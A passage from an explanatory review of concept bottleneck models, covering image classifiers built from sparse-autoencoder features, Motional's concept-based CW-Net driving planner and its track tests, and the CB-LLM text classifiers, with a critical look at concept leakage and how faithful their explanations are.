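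Their remedy is a further loss term, L_mono, which penalises any single correction that increases the loss, at random points in random orders. Adding it to L_int cut the share of harmful orders to 51.4%, with accuracy steady at about 78%. The worst point in an order raised the average loss by only 0.0054 with L_int alone and by 0.0004 with both terms, so the 91.2% mostly counts very small increases. But these are averages over all the test photographs, and an expert corrects one photograph at a time. Corrections could help on most birds and do serious damage on a few, even when the average increase is close to zero.

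## Image classifiers rebuilt on concepts taken from a trained network

Koh and colleagues could train their concept encoders because radiologists had already labeled the knee X-rays and crowd workers had labeled the bird photographs. Most image collections have no such labels, and paying people to add them is expensive. Later designs therefore use other AI models to propose the concepts, label the images, or both. This makes bottlenecks practical for ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, but it also means that perhaps nobody has checked whether a concept score measures the concept it is named after.

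### Concepts from a language model

In the "label-free" design of 2023, a language model lists visual features for each category. CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, then rates how well each feature's name fits each training image. A new layer on top of an existing image classifier learns to reproduce these ratings, and a sparse linear layer (most of its weights are zero) computes the category from the new layer's outputs. *Language in a Bottle* (2022) describes a similar design that passes CLIP's ratings directly to the final predictor.

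The concept lists can contain strange entries. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) found "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "a trackpad or mouse" among the concepts that earlier projects had used to identify birds. Crowd workers rated the concepts in *Language in a Bottle* for factuality and groundability, and such ratings can catch entries like these.

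### Why random concepts can work

An image classifier usually ends by computing, for each category, a weighted sum of d internal values. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, replaced the concept layer with random numbers, so that each of its k "concepts" was a meaningless mixture of those values. They proved that a final predictor using these mixtures can imitate the original weighted sum with an expected squared error E(k) that satisfies

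E(k) ≤ λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² when k < d, and E(k) = 0 when k ≥ d

Here w holds the original weights, and λ_max measures how much the internal values vary along the direction where they vary most. The bound shrinks steadily as the number of concepts k grows and reaches zero when k equals the number of internal values.

For example, suppose a classifier with two internal values, z₁ and z₂, computes its total for "crow" as 3z₁ − z₂. Two random concepts, named "pizza" and "violin", have the scores p = z₁ + z₂ and v = z₁ − z₂. A final predictor that gives these scores weights of 1 and 2 computes p + 2v = 3z₁ − z₂, the original total. The rebuilt model loses no accuracy, but its explanation attributes every "crow" prediction to the "pizza" and "violin" concepts.

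With only one of the two concepts, the final predictor could not reconstruct the total in general. That is the reason for limiting the number of concepts. Srivastava and colleagues measure it by the number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight per category:

NEC = (1/C) Σ_r Σ_k 1[W_kr ≠ 0]

C is the number of categories and W_kr is the weight of concept k for category r. The table gives some of the accuracy figures. The averages cover six limits from 5 to 30. CIFAR-10 has ten categories.

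| Images and underlying network | Random, NEC 5 | Random, average | Label-free, NEC 5 | VLG-CBM, NEC 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, network trained on birds | 68.9% | 73.4% | 53.5% | 75.8% |
| Birds, CLIP | 25.4% | 40.1% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet, network trained on ImageNet | 41.5% | 62.0% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% | 77.5% | 84.1% | 88.6% |

The limit separates random concepts from VLG-CBM, the model that Srivastava and colleagues propose, more clearly in some cases than in others. On the birds, random concepts reached 68.9% with only five per species and beat the label-free model by 15 points. The underlying network had already learned to identify these species, so a few arbitrary mixtures of its internal values are probably enough to tell them apart. With CLIP, which had no such training, random concepts reached 25.4%. A bottleneck's retained accuracy is therefore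 evidence that its concept names are right only if meaningless concepts would have lost that accuracy.

Limiting the number of concepts a model uses also makes short explanations more complete. Explanations often show only the five most important concepts out of hundreds. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each bird species, 49.2% of the label-free model's answers changed, as did 81.4% of the *Language in a Bottle* model's. For VLG-CBM, trained with an NEC of 5, 0.12% changed.

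### A way around the limit

VLG-CBM gets its labels from Grounding DINO, a detector that draws boxes around whatever matches a text description. To save computation, VLG-CBM runs the detector for a concept only on photographs of the categories for which the language model proposed it. If the language model proposed "red crest" only for cardinals, the label will be "no" for all other birds, even those that have one. As with the species-level labels that Koh and colleagues used, the concept layer can then do well by recognising the species.

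In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a low limit on the number of concepts per prediction rules out leakage. They replaced every concept name with a random phrase such as "bird pizza", and the model still came close to the original network's accuracy on birds while using between one and two concepts per prediction. When the detector looked for every concept in every photograph, accuracy dropped substantially with both real and random names. A low limit therefore can't rule out leakage if the concept labels give away the category.

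### Starting from the network's own features

De Santis and colleagues at MIT and the Politecnico di Milano suspected that concept lists written in advance often include concepts that are useless for the task or impossible to learn from the images. Their method instead takes the concepts from a classifier that already performs the task. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) had described a similar method, but it required a person to name each concept by looking at its images.

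The first step trains a sparse autoencoder on a, the list of internal values that the classifier computes just before its final layer. The autoencoder turns a into feature activations h and then tries to rebuild a from them:

h = ReLU(W_Eᵀ(a − b_D) + b_E), â = W_Dᵀh + b_D

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between a and â plus a penalty on the size of h, and the penalty keeps the number of features active at once small. For the bird network, which has 512 internal values, an average of fewer than eight features were active per photograph.

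GPT-4.1, a language model that accepts images, then names each feature. It receives ten images that strongly activate the feature, with the responsible regions highlighted, and ten that do not activate it. The prompt forbids category names. After merging near-identical names, De Santis and colleagues had 278 concepts for birds, 73 for skin lesions and 2,648 for ImageNet.

They regard a feature's name as only a hypothesis about what the feature does, so they trained a new concept layer rather than using the autoencoder's features as the bottleneck. For each concept, GPT-4.1 labeled about 1,000 images as showing it or not. Half of these images activated the feature and half did not, and GPT-4.1 labeled them in grids of 25, with 25 strongly activating images as a reference. The concept layer learns to predict these labels from a, and a sparse linear layer learns to predict the category from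 the concept scores. The original classifier's earlier layers stay frozen, and the finished model does not contain the autoencoder.

### Accuracy with about five concepts

De Santis and colleagues limit the model to an average of five contributing concepts, a looser limit than the "only five concepts for each prediction" described in MIT's *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* (2026). For each image and category, they multiply each concept score by its weight, ignore the sign, and count the fewest concepts needed to make up 95% of the total. The number of contributing concepts (NCC) is the average of this count over all images and categories.

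In one of their examples, an image of a great grey shrike, the concept "black mask across eyes" contributed 4.64, and the next four concepts contributed 1.75, 1.60, 0.30 and 0.23. If the other 273 added nothing, as their printed sum of 0.0 suggests, the total is 8.52. Three concepts cover 94% of it and four cover 97%, so the count is four. Another image may need more than five. Across the bird task, 271 of the 278 concepts had a non-zero weight for at least one species.

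The table compares accuracy at an NCC of 5. DN-CBM is an earlier design that applies a sparse autoencoder to CLIP and names each feature after the nearest word in CLIP's representation. It works only with CLIP, so its low scores may be due partly to the underlying network. The VLG-CBM row is for the version in which the detector looks for every concept in every image, which required too much computation for ImageNet.

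| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| De Santis and colleagues' model | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM, every concept in every image | 69.1% | 64.6% | – |
| Label-free | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| DN-CBM | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |

The new model scores three to seven points lower than the original network but higher than other bottleneck models under the same limit. De Santis told MIT that uninterpretable models still outperform theirs.

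The new model leads earlier designs only if the original VLG-CBM is left out. With an NEC of 5, which is stricter than an NCC of 5, the new model reached 72.5% accuracy on birds and 71.2% on ImageNet, while the original VLG-CBM reached 75.8% and 73.2%. Leaving it out seems fair after the "bird pizza" result, but the choice shows that an accuracy ranking reveals little about explanations.

The bird result is also less impressive when compared with the random concepts of Srivastava and colleagues, which reached 68.9% at the same NEC on what appears to be a very similar network, a difference of under four points. The difference on ImageNet is almost 30 points, which is much better evidence that the choice of concepts matters.

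De Santis and colleagues ran their own control on the birds, giving GPT-4.1 random phrases to label without the reference images. The real concepts did better than the random phrases at an NCC of 3 to 5, but the two were similar from about 10 upward. They acknowledge that limiting the NCC does not eliminate leakage, since models trained on random words still do far better than chance, and they suggest adding more bottleneck layers. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) tests a related idea by spreading the concepts over a hierarchy of small decisions. This lowered the accuracy that random concepts could achieve on CIFAR-10, but that accuracy still reached 75%, compared with 10% for guessing.

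### How good the machine-made labels are

Debole and colleagues compared machine-made labels with existing ones, either made by people or built into the dataset, on birds, celebrity faces and Shapes3D, a set of artificial scenes that Almudévar and colleagues also used. They measured precision, the share of a model's labels that were right, and recall, the share of the right labels that it found. On birds, Grounding DINO had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90. On faces, the best labeler was LLaVA, a small language model that accepts images, with 0.69 and 0.67. On Shapes3D, CLIP scored only 0.32 and 0.30, although the concepts were plain colours, sizes and shapes. Debole and colleagues suspect that artificial scenes are too unlike the images these models learned from.

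The figures also depend on the set-up. Srivastava and colleagues had tested Grounding DINO on the same bird dataset and found a precision of about 0.72 and a recall of 0.97.

Bottlenecks trained on poor concept labels often predicted the category well. On Shapes3D, where the task was to detect a red pill, the label-free model scored 0.96 out of 1 for its answers, close to the 0.99 of a bottleneck trained on the true concepts. Its concept scores were far worse, at 0.31 against 0.99. The concept score is the area under the ROC curve, and random scores would get about 0.5, so 0.31 is odd and safer to use for ranking the models than as an absolute level. The results for faces were similar. Debole and colleagues conclude that good answers don't guarantee good concepts, and the random-concept results support this with different evidence.

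One of their baselines illustrates the problem with labels that reveal the category. They labelled its training images by asking LLaVA whether each concept was present, in a prompt that first named the image's category. For the faces, the category was the person's gender, so LLaVA could have answered questions about a moustache or lipstick from that alone. The trained model had a leakage score of 0.99 out of a maximum of 1.

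None of this tested GPT-4.1, which may be a better labeler. De Santis and colleagues compared its labels for 293 bird attributes with those of crowd workers. It agreed with the workers on 69.5% of labels when given 25 photographs at a time, and on 74.0% when given one at a time. Labeling ImageNet one photograph at a time would have raised the cost from $370 to $9,250. The human labels contain many mistakes, so these figures probably understate GPT-4.1's accuracy, but many of its labels could still be wrong.

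The new concept layer reproduced GPT-4.1's labels well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.90 on birds. De Santis and colleagues point out that this shows the labels are consistent and learnable, but does not show that the model has learned the intended concept. Like Knab and colleagues, they note that the field has no systematic way to check whether it has.

They also repeated the procedure with InternVL3.5, an openly available model, in place of GPT-4.1. The new concept layer matched its labels much less closely, scoring 0.74 on birds and 0.71 on ImageNet. Accuracy at an NCC of 5 fell from 72.2% to 56.8% on ImageNet, but only from 73.7% to 71.4% on birds. They suggest that the bird dataset may be more prone to leakage. If so, the bird model's accuracy depends much less on correct concepts than its explanations imply.

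### The origin of the concepts and the computation

Andreas Hotho, a data scientist who was not involved in the work, told MIT that the work offers a path toward "explanations that are more faithful to the model". This could mean that the concepts come from the original network or that the rebuilt model computes its answers the way the original did, and there is better evidence for the first.

When De Santis and colleagues replaced the original networks' internal values with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the networks kept about 97 to 98% of their accuracy, so the features contain most of the information the networks needed. But the features reach the finished model only through GPT-4.1's names and labels. For skin lesions, some names referred to skin tone. The researchers suspect that the highlighting had marked the skin around a mole and that GPT-4.1 overinterpreted it. A layer trained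 on those labels would learn skin tone even if the original network never used it.

Both models share every layer up to a and differ after that. The rebuilt model's final layer learned from the true categories rather than from the original's answers. De Santis and colleagues report the accuracy of both models but not how often they agree. On birds, the accuracies are 76.7% and 73.7%, so the models could give the same answer on anywhere from 50% to 97% of photographs. The shared layers make a figure near the top of that range more likely, but confirming it would require comparing the models' answers directly.

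Even perfect agreement would not be enough. The pizza-and-violin model agrees with its original on every input, and its explanations are still worthless.

The one reported correction has the same limitation. The rebuilt model mistook a skin lesion for basal cell carcinoma, mainly because of a high score for "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", and setting that score to zero produced the right diagnosis. This shows that the rebuilt model's diagnosis depended on the score, but not whether the original network made the same mistake, or made it for the same reason. Testing that would require removing the corresponding feature from the original network's internal values and checking whether its diagnosis also changed.

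## A self-driving car that plans through named concepts

De Santis and colleagues' results leave it unclear whether a rebuilt classifier's explanations apply to the original network or only to the rebuilt one. The same problem arises with the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which adds a layer of named concepts to the software that chooses a car's path. A team from MIT and Motional, a self-driving car company, built CW-Net and tested it in a real vehicle. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, by Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, first described the system in November 2024, and Nature published a later version on 2 September 2026. The figures below for concept accuracy and driving, and the study of 120 people, come from the 2024 version.

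Kenny and colleagues call CW-Net's explanations "causally faithful" because the car's planner chooses a path based on the concepts the driver sees.

### From the scene to a trajectory

The car's perception software turns sensor data into s, a symbolic description of the scene that covers the surrounding road users, the map and the route. The motion planner takes s and returns a trajectory for the car to follow. The original planner does this in four steps:

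1. An encoder H summarises the scene as a list of numbers, h.
2. A generator G proposes k candidate trajectories, τ₁ to τ_k.
3. A second encoder E combines h with each candidate and returns a list of internal values, z_i.
4. A reward layer R turns each z_i into a single number, r_i, which estimates how closely the candidate resembles what a human driver would do.

The planner picks the candidate with the highest reward. Kenny and colleagues trained it on 80 hours of expert driving with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour, so no one has to write the reward formula by hand.

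CW-Net replaces only the last step. A concept classifier C turns z_i into scores for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", and a new reward layer R′ turns those scores into a reward:

original planner: r_i = R(z_i)

CW-Net: r′_i = R′(C(z_i))

H, G and E stay unchanged. C and R′ train together but have different targets. C learns to predict labels for the type of scene. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, published with the Nature paper, reports that the training set held 130 million examples, each with several labeled concepts. R′ learns to give the highest reward to the trajectory the original planner chose, so it imitates that planner rather than the human drivers.

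R′ receives only the concept scores, so there is no side channel between z_i and the reward. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Motional's account of the work (Tomov, 2026), bases the claim of causal faithfulness on this. But the scores can explain at most the choice among the candidates, because G proposes the candidates directly from the scene, before any concept score exists. If G never proposes a trajectory that moves left around an obstacle, the car will not move left, and the scores will not show why.

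### Poor concept scores and unchanged driving

Kenny and colleagues compared the two planners on nuPlan, a large driving benchmark, in simulations where the planner's choices determine where the car goes next. The original planner was competitive with the top entries in the nuPlan challenge, though slightly weak at starting from a stop. CW-Net's results differed from the original planner's by less than 1% on every metric.

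The concept scores were much weaker. On data held back from training, mean accuracy was 54%, precision 23% and recall 77%. On average, fewer than one in four of the concepts that CW-Net reported were present, and it missed about a quarter of those that were. Precision tends to be low for rare concepts because the many scenes without them leave more room for false alarms. Still, a driver who sees a concept light up needs to know how often it is wrong. MIT News attributes accurate concept detection in a wide range of settings to the size of the training set, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The AI newsletter The Rundown notes in *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* that the Nature version also has errors in concept classification.

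Leakage may explain why driving stays almost unchanged with such unreliable scores. Joint training encourages leakage, and this design makes it particularly easy because the original planner needs only one number per trajectory, whereas a bird classifier needs a separate total for each of 200 species. A single concept score that varied slightly with r_i could therefore be enough for R′ to reproduce the original planner's choices. Alternatively, the scores may be wrong in consistent ways that R′ can learn to use.

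In either case, the unchanged driving is not evidence that the concept names are accurate. A more informative experiment would round the scores to yes or no before they reach R′, as in the Shapes3D comparison, and measure how much worse the driving gets.

### Why the highest percentage may not be the reason

C scores each candidate trajectory separately, but the dashboard shows only the scores for the trajectory the planner chose. This can mislead a driver even if every score is correct. In the invented example below, R′ is a weighted sum and the planner has two candidates, one that stops and one that continues.

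| Concept | Weight | Score, stopping | Contribution, stopping | Score, continuing | Contribution, continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching stopped vehicle | 4.0 | 0.60 | 2.40 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Close to another vehicle | −1.0 | 0.72 | −0.72 | 0.72 | −0.72 |
| Close to cyclist | 3.0 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Reward | | | 1.71 | | 1.31 |

The car stops because 1.71 is larger than 1.31. The dashboard shows the driver "close to another vehicle" at 72% and "approaching stopped vehicle" at 60%. The first concept contributed the same amount to both candidates, so it had no effect on the choice, although the driver would naturally take it as the main reason. The whole margin of 0.40 came from a difference of 0.10 in the second concept's score, and the dashboard shows neither that difference nor the weights.

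The example also points to a problem with the names. The training labels describe types of scene, and all the candidate trajectories belong to the same scene. If the scores reflected only the scene, every candidate would get the same reward under any R′, not just a weighted sum, and the planner would have no basis for choosing. The choice must therefore depend on differences between trajectories. Some of these fit the names well, since one path may pass closer to a parked car than another. Others may reflect how human-like a trajectory is, which has nothing to do with the names.

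### The stop beside a traffic cone

Kenny and colleagues tested CW-Net on a closed course or private lot with an experienced safety driver, a support engineer and a researcher in the car. A screen showed a map with the detected objects, the planned trajectory and the concept scores as percentages.

At one location the car reliably stopped next to a traffic cone, and the driver assumed that the cone was the cause. But the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before the car stopped, although there was no vehicle ahead. Kenny and colleagues therefore suspected that the planner was matching the scene to training examples with stopped vehicles. They removed the cone and repeated the drive. The car stopped in the same place, and the concept score and speed followed almost the same course as in the first run. When the two runs were aligned in time, the distance between them was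 1.12 for the concept score and 1.6 for the speed, compared with an average of more than 200 for random events. Across all the tests, the car tended to slow down when this score rose above 0.5.

The second drive shows that the driver was wrong about the cone. It is weaker evidence for the other explanation, because something else at that location, such as a feature of the map, could have caused both stops.

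The score may also describe the trajectory rather than the scene. C works from z_i, which combines the two, and drivers usually brake when they approach a stopped vehicle, so C could have learned to give braking trajectories a high score for "approaching stopped vehicle". If the planner then chose to brake for some other reason, the score would rise just before the car slowed, as it did here. Comparing the scores of all the candidates at that moment would help separate the two cases. High scores for every candidate would suggest that C was responding to something in the scene that it classified as a stopped vehicle. If only the braking candidates scored high, that would suggest the score mostly described braking.

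A concept intervention would test the causal claim directly by giving every candidate the same low score for "approaching stopped vehicle", leaving the other scores unchanged, and checking whether the planner still chose to stop. The checks on the track changed the scene or the car's position instead. CW-Net's structure guarantees that R′ uses the scores as a group, but not that this score caused the car to stop at the cone.

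Kenny and colleagues maintain that the explanation is causally faithful even though no vehicle was there, because it gives the planner's actual, mistaken reason for stopping. A faithful explanation of a mistake does have to include the mistake, but that principle applies here only if the score really represents a stopped vehicle. A false alarm and a wrong name look the same on the dashboard, and with a precision of 23%, either is possible. Kenny and colleagues also concede that CW-Net can show that a scene resembles training scenes with stopped vehicles, but not why it resembles them. Their earlier system, PW-Net, compared each scene with specific examples, and they suggest that combining examples with concept types might help.

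### The stop near parked vehicles

The car also stopped repeatedly just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver blamed the zone, but the concept scores pointed to "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles and switched self-driving back on, the score fell and the car began to move. Kenny and colleagues fitted the relationship between this score and the car's speed across their tests, and found that this relationship accurately predicted when the car stopped and started in this incident.

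The result suggests that the parked vehicles were the cause, but the driver had changed several things at once. The car was in a new position relative to everything around it, perhaps including the zone, and it was starting again after a person had driven it. The restart could matter because the planner had a known weakness at starting from a stop. Moving the parked vehicles instead of the car would have been a cleaner test.

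The larger problem is that the car in this incident ran a different version of CW-Net, as a footnote in the 2024 paper mentions. In this version, the concept classifier runs in parallel with the layer that chooses the trajectory, so its scores do not affect the driving. Setting "close to another vehicle" to zero would have changed only the dashboard. The score may still have tracked something the planner used, and it evidently helped the driver find a way out. But the argument for causal faithfulness does not apply here, because it depends on R′ having no input other than the concepts.

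### The cyclist

In the third set of tests, the driver approached a cyclist and switched on self-driving at whatever speed felt safe. The car stopped every time, and the driver assumed it had stopped for the cyclist. But the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver gradually noticed this and began to hand over control at lower speeds.

Afterwards, Kenny and colleagues found that the perception software had detected the cyclist but the planner had no suitable input features for cyclists. The planner had chosen trajectories that would have hit the cyclist, so the driver's extra caution was justified. Separate rule-based safety systems had overruled the planner and stopped the car.

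This is the most convincing of the incidents because an analysis of the planner's inputs and trajectories confirmed what the concept score had only suggested. A low score for one concept does not by itself rule out the corresponding influence, even when the concept scores are the final layer's only input. The classifier might have missed a cyclist whom the planner had taken into account, and such misses are not rare at an average recall of 77%. Or the cyclist might have influenced the planner through a different concept, such as one for nearby objects. An influence that has no concept of its own can reach R′ only through the other scores.

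Kenny and colleagues also suggest in their conclusion that the training data may have included too few scenes with cyclists, or that their training loss may have failed to compensate for rare concepts. Neither would explain much if the planner never received information about cyclists. The Rundown's account of the Nature version gives only the earlier explanation, that no one had configured the experimental planner to use cyclist inputs.

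The cyclist tests also show that the completeness of an explanation depends on which system it is supposed to cover. The car braked because of a safety system that uses no concepts, although Tomov writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it. The display gave information about the planner but no reason for the stop, so it was incomplete as an explanation of the whole car's behaviour.

### The original planner and its wrapped copy

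CW-Net keeps H, G and E unaltered but discards the original reward layer, so the wrapped planner differs from the original. The structural guarantee applies only to the wrapped planner, which chooses trajectories with R′(C(z_i)). Kenny and colleagues nonetheless call the cone explanation faithful to the "underlying motion planner", and MIT News reports that CW-Net leaves the original model unaltered.

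This is no drawback for someone in a car that runs CW-Net, because the wrapped planner chooses the path and the driver needs to know why it chose that path. The difference between the wrapped and original planners matters when engineers want to use the explanations to repair the original planner, or when a company wants to explain cars that still run it.

Comparing the two planners' performance can't show whether one's explanations apply to the other, just as similar accuracy couldn't show this for the rebuilt bird classifier. If the planners differ at one moment in 200, their average performance might be nearly the same, but that moment could be a sudden stop, which is the kind of event people want explained.

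How well an explanation of the wrapped planner applies to the original depends on where the cause lies. The cyclist finding applies to both planners, because they receive the same input and neither has suitable features for cyclists. The cone finding may apply only to the wrapped planner. If the cause is in E, both planners might stop at the same spot, but if it is in C or R′, only the wrapped one would. As a simple first check, the researchers could run the original planner there. If it also stopped, they could remove from z_i the information that C uses to score "approaching stopped vehicle" and see whether the original planner then drove on.

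The parallel version used near the parked vehicles can describe a planner without making it depend on the concepts, but it doesn't guarantee that the concepts had anything to do with the decision. Placing the concepts in the path to the output makes the decision depend on them, but it also creates a second planner. Neither version alone guarantees a causal link between the explanation and the original planner's decisions.

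### What the user studies measured

The track tests had no control group, so Kenny and colleagues followed them with an online study of 120 people. Each participant saw simulated versions of the three incidents. One group received CW-Net's explanation and the other a generic one, so that both had about the same amount to take in. Participants then rated how much they agreed with the driver's initial, incorrect belief.

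The average rating was 3.37 (standard deviation 1.63) with CW-Net's explanation and 5.46 (standard deviation 0.89) with the generic one. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The group averages were about 1.6 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d = 1.58), which is a very large effect by the usual standards of psychology.

In the study, the explanations changed people's minds, and the researchers had independent reasons to think the initial beliefs were wrong. But the study doesn't show that an explanation has to be faithful to have this effect. Someone who reads that the car stopped because of nearby vehicles will probably become less confident that it stopped for the passenger zone, even if a person made up the explanation. The parked-vehicle case comes close to demonstrating this, since participants learned about a concept score that had no causal role in the stop. A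 third group given plausible but false explanations would have shown how much of the effect depended on the explanations being correct.

Later studies asked people to predict what the car would do, which is closer to what a safety driver needs. The Rundown describes two: an online study with nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts, and a study of situational awareness with 99 participants left after attention checks. The second compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. The researchers reported better predictions in both studies, including during surprising events in the second. Neither The Rundown nor MIT News gives effect sizes, so these findings are hard to compare with the 2024 result.

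The study of 99 people used recordings of a person driving the car manually on public roads. If participants had to predict the car's movement in these recordings, they were predicting what a human driver did, and the concepts could have helped by drawing attention to relevant parts of the scene. Seeing "approaching stopped vehicle" on a display is a good reason to expect braking, whoever is driving. That would be useful in a car, but it would not be evidence that the concepts explain the planner's decisions.

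### Better predictions and faithful explanations

An explanation can help people predict what a system will do without being faithful. If a dashboard light came on half a second before a car braked, people who watched it would become very good at predicting stops but would learn nothing about their causes. Jacovi and Goldberg's system of highlighted words and punctuation illustrates the same point about decisions.

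The cyclist tests show that the reverse is also possible. The driver originally believed that the car would stop for the cyclist, and it did every time. Someone who relied on the concept score instead, and did not know about the backup system, might have expected a collision and been wrong every time. Yet the score was a better indication of what the planner was doing. A test that counted only correct predictions about the car would have ranked the driver's misleading belief above the score.

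Predictions are better evidence of faithfulness when they are about a change whose effect depends on which cause is the true one. In the cone incident, the driver's theory implied that the car would drive on once the cone was gone, and the theory suggested by the concept score implied that it would stop again. In a study of many such cases, participants would see an explanation, learn that someone had removed an object or changed a concept score, and predict the planner's new trajectory. An unfaithful explanation could still lead to correct predictions if the cause it gave happened to occur together with the true one, but less often than when people only have to predict the next few seconds of an ordinary drive.

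The study would also need to control for information about the scene. One group could see concept scores from a separate classifier trained on the same labels but not connected to the planner. If this group predicted as well as people who saw CW-Net's scores, the benefit would come from the description of the road. If it did worse, particularly when the planner made a mistake, that would be evidence that CW-Net's scores convey something about the planner itself.

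CW-Net may be useful to a safety driver even if most of the benefit comes from its description of the road, provided that the description arrives in time. On the project page, which The Rundown summarises, the researchers call CW-Net a proof of concept, tested in limited scenarios with one type of planner. They add that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages and that a production display must not distract drivers. No study has established whether the system reduces crashes.

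## CB-LLM, a concept layer added to a language model

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) added a concept layer to existing language models to build text classifiers and text generators, which they called CB-LLMs. Steerling-8B, by contrast, was trained with a concept layer from the start. A text classifier needs only one number per category, much as CW-Net needs one per trajectory, but a text generator has to choose each word from a vocabulary of many thousands.

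### A text classifier in five steps

Sun and colleagues used four datasets. SST2 consists of sentences from film reviews and Yelp Polarity of customer reviews, all labeled positive or negative. AG News has news items in four categories, and DBpedia has encyclopedia entries in 14. They built each classifier in five steps:

1. ChatGPT lists concepts for each category separately. For negative Yelp reviews, the prompt gives four examples, including "Overpriced", and asks for 100 more. The final lists contain between 208 and 476 concepts per dataset.
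2. A sentence-embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, scores how similar each concept's name is to each training text. This took less than two hours for DBpedia. Asking a language model about every pair would have taken 267 million queries.
3. A correction sets a score to zero if it is negative, or if the concept comes from the list for a different category than the text's own.
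4. The concept layer, together with the language model beneath it, learns to reproduce the corrected scores.
5. A sparse linear layer learns to predict the category from the concept scores, after the model has set any negative scores to zero.

The table shows accuracy for models built on RoBERTa-base, a small language model. The LLM-labeled model is the CB-LLM researchers' version of two earlier designs, one of them Text Bottleneck Models, in which a language model judges whether each concept is present. To limit computation, they had Llama 3 8B label only 1,000 texts per dataset for this model.

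| Model | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 94.6% | 97.8% | 95.1% | 99.2% |
| CB-LLM | 94.1% | 98.1% | 94.5% | 99.3% |
| CB-LLM without step 3 | 90.1% | 93.1% | 90.1% | 98.3% |
| LLM-labeled model | 92.7% | 95.3% | 89.7% | 98.4% |

The full CB-LLM stayed within 0.6 points of the ordinary model on every dataset and was slightly ahead on two. Sun and colleagues write that even without the correction in step 3, CB-LLM significantly outperformed the LLM-labeled model, but in these results it did worse on three of the four datasets. The correction therefore accounts for most of CB-LLM's success.

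### Concept labels that depend on the answer

Step 3 uses the true category of each training text. Suppose a negative review reads "the tacos were delicious, but they overcharged us", and its similarity score for "Delicious food" is 0.5. The correction changes that score to 0 because "Delicious food" is on the list for positive reviews, even though this review praises the food. The correction will also remove some real errors, since a sentence-embedding model can rate "the food was awful" as similar to "Delicious food". But it also lets the concept layer match its labels by first predicting the category, as the bird models could with species-level labels. Accuracy would rise whether the correction improved the labels or only made them reveal the category.

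Some of CB-LLM's explanations suggest that some concept scores mostly indicate that a review is positive. Sun and colleagues print the five largest contributions for three randomly chosen texts per dataset. For a favourable review of a Cirque du Soleil show, "Engaging podcasts" ranked first and "Thorough examinations" fourth. "Engaging podcasts" also appeared for a favourable review of a place that served sushi, ranked below "Responsive concierge service". Neither review mentions podcasts.

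However, the scores can't depend on the category alone. One Yelp review praised the lobster tails but complained about prices, and the model classified it as negative because of the complaint. When Sun and colleagues removed the concept "Overpriced" from the model, the classification changed to positive, with "Amazing flavors" and "Generous portion sizes" contributing the most. These two concepts must therefore have scored above zero even though the model had originally classified the review as negative.

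Removing the concept "Overpriced" changed the answer from negative to positive for 2,726 test reviews. A separate language model judged that 2,162 of them (79%) described something as overpriced. This is some evidence that the concept's name is accurate, because its score decided how these reviews were classified. The evidence would be stronger if it included the corresponding percentage for negative reviews whose classification did not change, since complaints about price may be common in those too.

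### What the human raters judged

Sun and colleagues measured what they call faithfulness with two surveys on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks.

In the "activation faithfulness" survey, workers saw the name of a concept and the five texts that activated it most, and rated how well the name fitted the texts on a scale from 1 to 5. Three workers rated each of the five most strongly activated concepts in each dataset, giving 15 ratings per dataset and 60 per model.

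| Model | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM | 3.47 | 4.33 | 4.53 | 4.13 | 4.12 |
| Comparison | 3.47 | 2.67 | 2.73 | 2.13 | 2.75 |

In the "contribution faithfulness" survey, workers saw a text, the predicted category and two lists of five concepts, and chose the better explanation. Three workers judged each of five texts per dataset, giving at most 60 comparisons, and the researchers discarded answers that contradicted the worker's own ratings. Workers preferred CB-LLM's list in half of the comparisons and called it clearly better in 27.7%.

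The paper describes the baseline inconsistently. In the main text it is the LLM-labeled model, but the appendix describes a random baseline, with randomly chosen texts in the first survey and randomly chosen concepts in the second. The sample question in the appendix seems to use the random baseline, since its second list explains a negative prediction with "Excellent odor removal" and "Competitive interest rates". If the baseline was random, the tie on SST2 means that workers thought the concept names fit the highest-scoring texts no better than they fit randomly chosen texts.

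The first survey provides evidence about whether the concept names are accurate, because the texts show how the concept score behaves. But it covers only 20 of 1,148 concepts, chosen because they activate strongly, and only the top five texts for each. A concept named for complaints about price would pass if those complaints scored highest, even if every other negative review scored moderately high. The top texts can also match a name only loosely. Those for "Clever and unexpected humor" include a sentence mocking a film for treating a knee in the crotch as inherently funny.

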